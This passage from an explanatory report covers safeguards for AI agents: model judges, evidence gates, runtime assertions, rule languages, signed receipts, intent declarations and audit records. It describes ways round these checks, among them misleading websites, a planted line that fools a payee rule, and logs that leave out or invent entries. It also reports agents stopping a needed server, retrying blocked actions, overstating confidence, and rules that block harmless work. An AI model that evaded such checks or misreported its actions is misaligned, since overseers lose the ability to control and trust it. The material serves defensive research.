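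Judges did much better in other tests. Zhang and colleagues built another GPT-5.4 judge, modelled on Progent, which stopped all 40 ordinary unsafe actions but allowed seven of the 30 they had designed to mislead it. In four of those seven, the user's request named a plausible but untrusted website, and the judge allowed the action on the grounds that the agent was only doing what the user had asked. The evidence gate stopped all 30 because the websites weren't on its approved list. That list would also block payments to a genuine supplier that nobody had added.

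In August 2026 Anthropic made review by a model judge the default in its coding agent on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while paid testers who saw the same commands rejected 13.6%. These figures come from the company that sells the product, but they differ too much from Zhang and colleagues' results to be dismissed. One likely reason for the difference is that a careful reader could tell the commands were dangerous, whereas a click on a convincing fake button looks harmless unless the judge knows who put the button there.

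Anthropic also gives its judge facts from outside the conversation. The judge receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes. Before an upload, the software checks whether the destination is public or private. These facts serve much the same purpose as certificates, though a model still determines what follows from them.

A judge can also improve with training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied malicious tools that behave normally until a particular final action triggers the harm. Judges without special training failed on the study's combined measure of safety and usefulness. A small model trained on structured records of each tool's behavior blocked 95.8% of the malicious actions and wrongly rejected 5.0% of the normal ones, although its score fell on unfamiliar kinds of task. The results of Zhang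 and colleagues are therefore good evidence against asking an untrained model to infer trust from text, but weaker evidence against model judges in general.

### Finding the predicates for a new tool

Five schemas cover only a small part of what agents can do, and someone has to write a new one for each new kind of action. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the predicates for 12 more tools, for which experts had defined 50 predicates. The model found 46% of the expert predicates when each had to be listed for the right tool and in the right form. It found 44 (88%) when predicates with similar meanings were grouped together.

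They then searched for attacks that exploited the omissions, which raised the count to 48. Experts added the last two, spending less than a minute per tool. Zhang and colleagues prove that this process must finish if a tool has a finite number of possible effects and each round of repair closes at least one gap.

The final 100% measures agreement with the experts' list, which existed before the test began. A new tool would have no such list, so the experts wouldn't know how many predicates they had left to find. Even in the proof, a schema counts as complete once each known effect of the tool has at least one predicate, whether or not that predicate is enough to make the action safe.

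How the gate would handle the mistaken server shutdown depends on the schema. If the schema required only low recent usage, the parsers could certify the figures on the cloud provider's web page, and the gate would allow the shutdown. If it required evidence that nothing needs the server, the parsers would find no such statement on the page, and the gate would ask or block.

### Limiting what a false reading can do

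A company can limit the damage an agent does when it is wrong about what is on the screen, rather than verify the content itself. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) divides the work, as CaMeL does, between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted content. The plan has branches for different situations, such as "if the item is in stock, order it", and the second model reports which situation applies. An attacker who fools the second model can change which branch the agent takes, but each branch has its own limits on which sites the agent may contact and what it may send. Software outside both models checks every web request and tool call against those limits.

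None of 199 attacks succeeded against the full system, but 87.4% succeeded when Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection each attack targeted. The system kept 97% of the usefulness of an earlier design that used the same planning method without these limits. On a broader set of 361 computer tasks, though, it completed 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, while the same model completed 51.0% without a fixed plan.

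These limits don't establish whether the item is in stock. If the user's permission depends on a condition that only untrusted content could settle, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it starts. In tests where the request left out a necessary value, such as a delivery address, it asked in 20 of 22 cases. In a follow-up on 11 tasks without an attack, the agent completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value. When the user told it to use the record on file instead, it completed none and stopped safely each time.

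Some facts an agent relies on appear only on the screen. For example, a shop's checkout page may send only the item's identifier when the agent places an order, so the software that checks the request has no price to compare with the user's $150 limit. The agent has to read the total from the page, where an advertisement or a customer review might show a different price. Zingrillo and colleagues list this as an open problem. A certificate for the price would help only if a parser could reliably tell the shop's total from the other numbers on the page.

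## Assertions checked at the moment an action takes effect

A certificate for a price describes the page as it was when the parser read it, and the shop could change the price before the agent clicks. Usage figures and signed test results also go out of date. Software can test the premise again just before the action takes effect, using a runtime assertion, a condition that a program evaluates while it runs. If the condition is false, the program stops or does something else.

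### From proofs to conditional writes

Assertions began as a tool for proving things about programs. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation

P {Q} R

which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition. For a program that divides one number by another, P might be "the divisor is greater than zero" and R "the remainder is smaller than the divisor". Hoare wanted programmers to prove such statements from the text of a program, without running it.

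Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, treated preconditions as part of a contract between two pieces of software. Eiffel Software explains that the client, the program that asks for a service, must satisfy the precondition, which protects the supplier, the program that provides the service. When an agent asks a cloud provider to stop a server, the agent is the client, so it should make sure nothing needs the server. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, could also test contracts while a program was running, which *Runtime consistency checking* describes as a first for an object-oriented language.

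Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, called assertions a potentially powerful tool that had seen little use. Eight years later, Hoare (2003), in *Assertions*, reported more than a quarter of a million of them in Microsoft's Office software. Programmers there used them mainly to find faults during testing, but many teams left them in the finished product because continuing in an untested state risked a crash. Hoare also recalled customers of the 1960s who accepted slower programs in return for a safety check on every use of an array (a numbered list of values), and who told him they didn't even want the option of removing it.

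When several programs share data, a precondition can be true when one of them tests it and false a moment later. Processors handle this with compare-and-swap, an instruction that replaces a value only if it still equals a value the program supplies. No other program can change the value between the comparison and the replacement. The preprint *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists several mechanisms derived from this idea. On the web, a program can read a document and its version tag, then send the tag back in an "If-Match" header along with its change. The server rejects the change if the document's tag has since changed. Amazon's database DynamoDB accepts a condition on the data itself, such as "only if the balance is at least $50".

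### Five minutes, two seconds, zero

Suppose the company now keeps a record for each server listing the systems that depend on it, and this time the server really is unused when the agent looks.

| Time | Event | Systems listed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The agent reads the record and plans the shutdown | 0 |
| 9:04:58 | The gate reads the record again and allows the shutdown | 0 |
| 9:04:59 | An engineer adds the payment system to the record | 1 |
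| 9:05:00 | The provider stops the server | 1 |

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a fact and acting on it, during which the fact can change. The agent's own check leaves a gap of five minutes, and the gate's later check cuts it to two seconds. An even later check would shorten the gap further, but some gap remains as long as the check and the action are separate steps.

A conditional write combines the check and the change into one step. The harness sends a single command that marks the server as stopped only if its record lists no dependent systems. The database blocks other changes to the record while it runs the command, so the engineer's update must come before or after. If it comes before, the condition is false and the server keeps running. If it comes after, her software can use a condition of its own to refuse to attach the payment system to a server already marked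 as stopped.

None of this would have prevented the original accident, in which the premise was already false when the agent read the figures.

### Which changes should stop an action

The simplest late check requires that nothing has changed since the agent looked. Most changes don't matter, so this check will often cause a false block, stopping an action that was safe. Zheng and colleagues built a test called ShiftGuard to measure how often this happens.

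ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. Each has a contract that lists the facts it requires. Promoting a snapshot of data, which makes it the official version, requires that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has already promoted it, that policy allows the promotion and that the data is intact. After the model proposes the operation, ShiftGuard changes something, and it pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In the snapshot example, the model has seen version 17 of the record:

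| Change before the action takes effect | Check that nothing changed | Check of the record's version | Check of the required facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and the record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone updates an audit field, and the record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

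Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) and replayed the same proposals under every check, so any difference in the results came from the checks. They also ran the sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, with a second program timed to make its change inside the check-to-use gap. This test used 3,520 prepared proposals for each check, of which 1,600 met a harmful change and 1,600 a harmless one.

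All three checks ran inside the write, and none let an unsafe write through. The check that nothing had changed blocked 100% of the harmless changes, the version check blocked 80%, and the check of the required facts blocked none. The version check blocked exactly those harmless changes that updated the record, which were four out of five by the test's design.

Zheng and colleagues also tried reading the record, checking the facts and then writing in a separate step. This allowed all 1,600 harmful actions, as many as with no check, because the second program was timed to change the record between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random, the separate check allowed at most 0.2% unsafe writes, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. A check just before the action is therefore good protection against accidents. Making the check part of the write matters more when an agent acts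 millions of times or when an attacker can choose the moment of the change.

The tests with random timing also give a better idea of how often false blocks occur. Sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second, and the agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and acting. The version check wrongly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. With 70% harmless changes, the agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the check of required facts, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the check that nothing had changed. Few company records change as fast as these did, but real agents often think for much longer than 0.3 seconds, which leaves more time for harmless changes to cause false blocks.

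### Who supplies the version number

A version check compares the current version with the one the agent saw, so the system has to record that earlier version. Zheng and colleagues first took the earlier version number from the model's own proposal, and the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of the replayed decisions.

Suppose the model reads version 17 of the snapshot's record but writes "18" in its proposal. The snapshot then fails validation, which moves the record to version 18. The check compares 18 with 18 and allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%.

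When the harness instead recorded the version as it passed the record to the model, no unsafe writes got through. Larger models would probably copy numbers more reliably, but the harness already has the correct number, so there is little reason to ask the model for it.

The models also stated how confident they were in each proposal, but a gate could not rely on this to decide which actions to check. 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. Zheng and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57, and two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49.

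Better calibration would not have solved this, because the models could not see the database's current state when they stated their confidence. That confidence therefore could not depend on whether validation had just failed. Zhao and colleagues' proof about situations that look identical to an agent also applies here.

### Five hazards that nobody had listed

The check of the required facts did best in these tests because it ignores everything outside the contract, but that also makes it vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that the contracts did not mention:

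- an approval expired before the agent granted access
- someone promoted a newer snapshot first
- another replacement of the same credential was already under way
- a new job began to refer to a file that the agent was about to delete
- other work used up the quota of computing capacity that the agent needed

The check missed all five changes in every trial because no clause covered them. The version check caught the first three because they updated the record the agent was about to write. The version check and the check that nothing had changed both missed the last two, which happened in other tables of the database.

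So although the cruder version check blocks some actions unnecessarily, it can catch a harmful change that nobody thought to list. It seems the better choice for rare actions that are hard to undo, where an extra block does little harm. For routine work on records that change often, a list of required facts is more practical, as long as somebody maintains it. A listed fact also has to come from a current source. When Zheng and colleagues made the policy clause read from an outdated copy of the permissions, the check missed every policy change, just as it did without the clause.

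They then tried to repair the contract for deleting files by adding the condition that nothing refers to the file. This stopped all 100 deletions in which the reference was already in the database. In another 100 trials, a second program was still adding the reference when the deletion began, and every deletion went through because the database tested the condition against a snapshot from before the second program finished. The repair that worked required both programs to lock the file's record first. The deletion then waited until the reference was complete and tested the condition afresh. None of 100 deletions went wrong, and the median time for an ordinary deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

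The company would need the same repair if it kept its list of dependencies in a separate table, because a condition on the server's own record would miss the engineer's update at 9:04:59. Her software and the agent's harness would both have to lock the server's record before doing anything. This is easy if one team runs both programs and much harder if the payment system belongs to another company.

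### What the agent does after a block

An agent that meets a block may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after 1,839 blocks in which no retry was safe:

| Explanation given to the model | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
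| A required condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| This particular condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The gate would have blocked the retries too, so the explanation affects wasted effort more than safety. But it is another reason to check specific facts, because a version check can report only that something changed, and the agent may then just read the new version number and resubmit.

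### Checking commands and edits before they run

Some premises of an action are small and technical, for example that a program is installed on the machine or that line 40 of a file still contains the code the agent read. In *Look Before You Leap*, also a preprint, Althoubi (2026) tested ways for ordinary software to check such premises in a few milliseconds.

The first set covers typed commands. Before a command runs, the software checks that its syntax is valid, that the program it names exists, and that the program's help text lists every option in the command. Althoubi tested these checks on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. They caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

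All 198 false blocks came from the check on options, because the software had failed to extract some real options from the help text. The checks on syntax and on the program's existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false blocks. A sensible gate could therefore block a command that fails either of those checks and only warn about an unfamiliar option. Althoubi also tried a version that gave no verdict on one ambiguous style of option, which lowered false blocks to 7.0%. Detection was unchanged, but it could not have fallen, because none of the invalid commands in the test used that style.

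A false-block rate of 10.0% would be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where four-fifths of the commands were invalid. A competent agent issues far fewer invalid commands. If 10 commands in 1,000 were invalid, the checks would catch nine or ten of them but also block about 99 valid ones, so roughly ten of every eleven blocks would be mistaken.

Althoubi created the invalid commands by altering valid ones, and they may not resemble the mistakes that models make. His only test on real model output used 42 commands and nine edits, all of them valid, so it could not show how many real errors the checks would catch. The checks also don't test whether a valid command is a good idea, so a correctly typed command to stop the payment system's server would pass.

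Althoubi's tests on code edits illustrate the check-to-use gap. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but a colleague first adds a line near the top. Everything below moves down by one line, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines without any error message. When Althoubi shifted files by a single line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of them.

An edit can instead quote the old text to be replaced. The software applies the edit only if it finds that text in exactly one place, so the quotation serves as an assertion about the file, like the expected value in compare-and-swap. In Althoubi's tests, exact matching never put an edit in the wrong place, but it applied only 17.6% of edits after the file had shifted or its indentation had changed. Accepting near matches raised this to 97.7% but put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. Near matching misplaced 39% of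 edits with two or more parts.

Althoubi's own tool accepts a near match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next candidate. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials but applied only about half of the single edits to altered files. An agent can usually recover from a refusal by rereading the file, but a misplaced edit may go unnoticed for weeks.

### A language for rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing checks on many kinds of action. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user to confirm. The transfer goes through if the recipient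 is the son, but waits for confirmation if it is a new colleague also called Bob.

A rule for the cost-cutting agent could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_shutdown
trigger StopServer
check !idle_for_45_days
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule can also stop the agent, make the model reconsider, or carry out a prepared action such as slowing a car. AgentSpec connects to the agent's loop before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes its task. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

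The rule is easy to read, but most of the work is in programming the function `idle_for_45_days`. Wang and colleagues' functions take the user's instruction and the agent's history so far as inputs. The number of idle days has to come from separate monitoring software, as it does for the same rule under Uchibeke's gate, so the programmer must make the function query that software instead. Even then, the function returns its answer before the action starts, so a small check-to-use gap remains.

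Wang and colleagues tested the language on simulated household robots. Without rules, the robots carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of danger. With rules, they carried out none, but they also completed fewer of the safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). For agents that write and run code, the rules detected more than 90% of risky programs. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, but a company would have to identify the risks itself.

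They also asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the system files in the examples. Others were much too broad. Given the guideline not to pour liquids where this could be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

### Rules that fire on harmless work

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often broad rules interfere with ordinary tasks. They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language that describes the order and timing of events and can express rules such as "no deletion unless someone has approved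 it earlier". They then replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent.

The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The replay shows only where a gate would have stepped in, because nobody reran the tasks to see whether the agent could have finished them another way. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this broad are suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

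The false blocks are partly due to the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains one message from the user, after which the agent works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. A rule that requires approval before payment therefore fires on every invoice that the user asked the agent to pay. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a simulated user answers questions, 52.5% of conversations contained explicit permission before the agent changed a record. The same rules would probably cause fewer false blocks there, but Kekatos and colleagues did not test this, because τ-bench contains no attacks to detect.

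Rules tied to particular facts did better. Suppose an agent reads its user's inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a normal run the payee is a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while in an attack the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email. The payment looks the same in both runs, so a rule has to use earlier steps to distinguish them. When Kekatos and colleagues limited the payment rule to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, the share of harmless banking runs it flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. Detection of successful attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

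The refined rule still flagged about a quarter of harmless runs, some of them presumably because people do need to pay someone new. It also had a new weakness, because it recognised known payees by the format of the text. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that named the attacker and looked like an entry from the account data, the rule accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged.

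A stronger version of the rule closed this hole by accepting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then had no effect, and the rule caught as many attacks as before without flagging any more harmless runs. The two versions give identical results on the original recordings, so a company that tested them only on ordinary traffic could not tell them apart. The stronger version still fails if an attacker can forge the lookup or has taken over the system that answers it.

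## Recording an agent's reasons before it acts

A logged justification is a record, made before or with an action, of the reasons and evidence given for it. If an agent stops a server and payments fail at the end of the month as a result, an engineer will want to know why the agent stopped it. A list of tool calls would show her which server was stopped and when. A logged justification could also show her that the agent based the shutdown on two weeks of usage figures.

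People use the idea for three quite different things:

- A free-text explanation is whatever the model writes about its action, such as the cost-cutting agent's remark that the server is unused.
- A structured declaration is a form that the agent must fill in before it acts, with fields for its goal, grounds and confidence.
- A decision record contains facts that software outside the agent has fetched, along with the rules and approvals applied to them.

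Free text is the easiest to collect but the hardest to check. One agent may write "idle" and another "seems abandoned" about the same figures, and software can't reliably compare the two. The agent may also write its explanation too late. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a design in which monitoring programs ask an agent to explain an action they have flagged, and the system signs and stores the answer. The signature fixes the wording, but the agent wrote it after acting, as Replit's agent did with its apology.

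### Receipts for actions

A signed action receipt is a small record that an agent attempted something. In the format described in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), it records the agent, the action, the time, the policy decision and the outcome. Each receipt also includes a digest of the previous one, forming a hash chain, so later edits and deletions can be detected, as in the log of Salfeld-Nebgen's hub.

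Other proposals from 2026 differ in how much of the decision they record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) records who decided, which tool the request concerned, the policy result and the time. *Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) links the decision to the evidence behind it. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) fits receipts into the public-log architecture of Birkholz and colleagues. These three proposals and Sahu's are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) also requires a reason, but only for the gate's decision, such as the rule that matched. A receipt could therefore meet the specification without including the agent's reason for wanting to stop the server.

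Who signs also matters. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes one existing scheme in which the agent's platform signs and another in which the agent signs. The paper proposes a design in which the receiving service signs. For the shutdown, the cloud provider would sign, so the company could not leave the event out of the provider's records.

Receipts can also expose an agent that misquotes its tools. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software running the agent signs a receipt for each tool result and extracts facts from it, such as prices and dates. If the model's output gives five search results and the receipt lists three, the software detects the mismatch. This check would catch an agent that reported 60 quiet days when the tool had returned 14. It would not have caught the cost-cutting agent, which quoted its figures correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

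### Declaring a reason at each step

To record the conclusion as well, Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, requires an agent to submit a declaration with every request to act. This too is an individual Internet-Draft, and its June version expires on December 30, 2026. For the shutdown, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `requested_action` | `Action::"StopServer"` |
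| `declared_goal` | Reduce monthly cloud costs |
| `reasoning_basis`, type | INFERENCE |
| `reasoning_basis`, description | No significant activity for 14 days, so the server is unused |
| `confidence_level` | 0.93 |
| `hem_urgency` (whether a person should decide) | NONE |

The type comes from a fixed list that distinguishes, for example, an inference from an explicit instruction or a predetermined rule. Other fields identify the session, the server and the credential. An agent that retries a refused action must also explain what has changed since the last attempt.

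The gate then handles the request in a fixed order:

1. It rejects the request if the declaration is missing or malformed.
2. It signs the declaration and writes it to a log that nobody can quietly alter.
3. It applies the company's policy, which may use the declared fields. One of Sato's examples lets an agent close a booking only if its confidence is at least 0.8.
4. If the policy allows the action, the gate lets it run and logs the outcome.
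5. It compares the name of the action that ran with the name in the declaration.

Logging the declaration before the action prevents anyone from fitting the reasons to the outcome. An agent that explained itself after the payments failed might cite a risk it had never considered. The log also includes actions that were refused, so an engineer can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

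Recording the reasons first doesn't make them honest or correct, and Sato describes the declaration as evidence of declared intent, not proof of it. The final comparison is also narrow, because it checks only whether the names of the declared and actual actions match. An agent that declared it would read usage figures and then stopped a server would trigger an alert. The June 10 version suspended the session after any mismatch until a person resolved it, but the June 30 version requires only a warning for a clear mismatch. The cost-cutting agent declared a shutdown and carried one out, so the names match. For a payment, they would match whether the agent sent $50 or $5,000.

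A policy that relies on declared confidence gives agents a reason to overstate it. Sato therefore adds a warning for agents whose confident requests the gate often refuses or escalates, measured over at least ten declarations. The warning uses a ratio that the draft defines in two incompatible ways. One definition divides the number of confident declarations by the number of refusals and escalations, and the other does the reverse. An agent with ten confident requests and one refusal would score 10 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second, against a threshold of 0.40. The draft's explanation of the ratio fits the second definition.

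Even if the formula were corrected, the warning would measure disagreement with the gate rather than error. The policy allowed the mistaken shutdown, so the agent's 0.93 would count in its favour.

### A record built outside the agent

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, a preprint from May, don't ask the agent for its reasons at all. They treat it as untrusted and let it only propose an action. Other software gathers the facts and assembles a Justification Proof, which despite its name is a structured record and not a mathematical proof:

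JP = (M, S, Π, R, B)

M specifies the action and its target. S is a snapshot of the relevant facts, and Π lists the policies applied, with their versions. R is the risk assessment, which determines how much approval the action needs. B limits the authority that an approval can release, by action, resource and time. It can also include obligations, such as repeating a check just before execution.

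He and Yu use the shutdown of a server as their own example, and say that such a record replaces the vague claim that it "appears unused". For the company's server, with invented details, the record could read:

| Part | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| M | Stop server `srv-204` | The agent's request, in standard form |
| S | Snapshot taken on October 27 at 09:04 UTC | The software that builds the record |
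| S | Dependent systems listed: 0 | Dependency database, last updated June 2 |
| S | Connections from other systems: 0 | Network monitoring |
| S | Period examined: October 13 to 27 (14 days) | Network monitoring |
| S | Owner: none recorded | Server inventory |
| Π | Shutdown policy, version 3: no dependent systems, and no connections for 45 days | Policy store |
| R | High risk: 31 of the required 45 days not examined | Calculated from S and Π |
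| B | No authority yet. If approved: stop `srv-204` only, within five minutes, after checking again for open connections | Calculated from Π and R |

An engineer can check each of these entries against a database, which she couldn't do with "appears unused". The record also exposes the gap in the agent's reasoning. Monitoring data from September would have shown the payment system connecting at the end of that month.

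Independent evaluators then examine the record. He and Yu's prototype has seven, in five classes: two check policy, two check dependencies, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one passes cases to a person. Each receives the same record and signs a vote to approve, reject or abstain, noting any objections. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human reviewer can each veto the action. If neither approvals nor rejections reach the number required, the system escalates the request. In the server case, the policy evaluators should reject the record because it doesn't meet the 45-day condition.

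If the evaluators approve an action, a program called the broker turns B into a temporary credential, which He and Yu call an Execution Identity. The broker may make the credential narrower than B but never wider. For `srv-204`, the credential would allow one shutdown of that server and expire after five minutes. The agent has no standing permission to stop servers, so this approval doesn't let it stop any others. In He and Yu's tests, an ordinary credential exposed 450 resources to change on average, while an Execution Identity exposed one.

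Those tests used 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of which He and Yu had designed to be unsafe, with flaws such as missing dependency data or outdated facts. The system blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a simpler policy check combined with standing permissions let 336 through. Separating the system's parts also helped, since with a single evaluator, 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to approval. He and Yu present the results as evidence that the software enforces its rules, not that the rules are right, and they give no false-block rate for the 7,600 legitimate requests.

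### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose the company tells its customers, "Our agent stops only unused servers." Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company could instead claim that every server the agent stopped in October met version 3 of the shutdown policy. An auditor could find this claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. One proven exception would contradict it, but supporting it requires evidence about every shutdown.

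Zhao sets three conditions for a verdict of "supported". The first is coverage, which is tested against a record that the agent does not write. Suppose the agent stops three servers, one of them without approval, and logs only the other two. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that stopped only those two. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the first. Zhao generalizes this into a proof that the audited party's own records can never establish support. The cloud provider's list of shutdowns would reveal the third server, as long as the agent can stop servers only through the provider.

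The approval must also cover the action's arguments, meaning its target and other details. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each email before an agent sends it. The agent's chat interface logs that the user clicked "confirm" for one message, but the separate authorization server has no approval for that recipient and file. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. For the shutdown, an approval to "stop idle servers" would not show that anyone had approved stopping `srv-204`. Zhao accepts batch approvals that list what they cover.

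The remaining condition is to check that no entries are missing (completeness) separately from checking that none have been changed (integrity). In the email example, the agent's signed log is intact and lists three messages, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. An intact chain also doesn't rule out that the holder of the signing key rewrote all of it, unless another party keeps a checkpoint, such as a copy of an earlier digest.

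Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this difference on coding agents. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also found omissions they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, rejected replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs.

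Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with the altered and original versions. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

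In a later test, Dai and colleagues used software that compared logs with a separate record kept outside the harness. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They had fixed its rules before the test began. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### A faithful record of a false reason

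A company can meet all three of Zhao's conditions and still have a false premise in its log. Suppose version 3 of the policy had no 45-day rule, and nobody had added the payment system to the dependency database. The record would match the database, the evaluators would approve, the credential would name `srv-204`, and the provider's log would match the agent's. An auditor could correctly conclude that the shutdown complied with the policy, even though it caused payments to fail.

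Signing a record also preserves any errors in it. He and Yu acknowledge that with incomplete data, their record "may faithfully encode the wrong basis for authorization". They also warn that evaluators who share a data source, like attesters who share a database, provide less protection than their number suggests. Even when the agent declares a reason, the log can't show whether that reason influenced the action.

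A second record can expose a false report if it contains evidence of what actually happened. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own log. Their record of messages to the model contained the same false result. But they had also recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A dependency that nobody wrote down has no comparable record to check against.

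Even a record of a false reason helps the engineer reconstruct what happened. She can see that the software consulted a database last updated in June and examined only 14 days of connections, so she knows what to fix. In He and Yu's tests, auditors could reconstruct 9,991 of 10,000 decisions from the full records, compared with 2,300 from standard logs. The record should also include failed attempts. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), a policy blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. A log of only the sent email would not show whether the agent had worked around the policy.

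A record also gives people something specific to contest. The payments team can object that 14 days could never reveal a monthly connection, without guessing what the agent believed. Because He and Yu keep every evaluator's vote and objections, the team could also find out whether a dependency checker had raised the problem and been outvoted.

The most immediate use may be finding similar cases. Once the payments have failed, the engineer can search for every shutdown based on less than 45 days of data and restart those servers before another outage. If the explanations were free text, she would have to guess each agent's wording.

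### Time, storage and personal data

The prototype by He and Yu took 58 milliseconds per decision on average, and 171 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Human review would take much longer. The median complete record was 11.2 kilobytes, so a million would need about 11 gigabytes. Connecting the inventory, monitoring and dependency databases, keeping them current and writing the approval rules is probably the larger burden. He and Yu recommend the system for high-stakes actions but not for routine reading.

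Simpler records add less overhead. Gupta reports that signing receipts and monitoring them slowed agents by less than 6.5%. He gives a false-alarm rate below 7% in his text but 9% in his results table. Dai and colleagues' separate record needed 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checked. As actually stored, it took 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. Sato's declarations require the model to write up to 1,500 characters of goals and reasons for every action. He expects them to save effort by discouraging pointless retries, but offers no measurements.

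Reasons can also contain personal data. An agent that handles refunds, for example, may give a customer's illness or bereavement as its reason. Sato bans personal data from the goal and reason fields and recommends that the gate scan for it, but concedes that a scan for names, phone numbers and email addresses may miss some personal data. An agent that obeys the ban might write only "exceptional circumstances", which would be little help to a customer contesting the decision.

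An unalterable log also conflicts with people's requests to erase their data. Sato mentions one remedy, cryptographic erasure, in which the company encrypts the personal data and later destroys the key, so the log stays intact but that part becomes unreadable. Gupta's receipts keep only digests of a tool's inputs and results, so somebody must store the originals elsewhere if anyone is to read them. A second record creates another copy to protect, so Zhao recommends including only the fields needed for the verdict and limiting who can read them and for how long.

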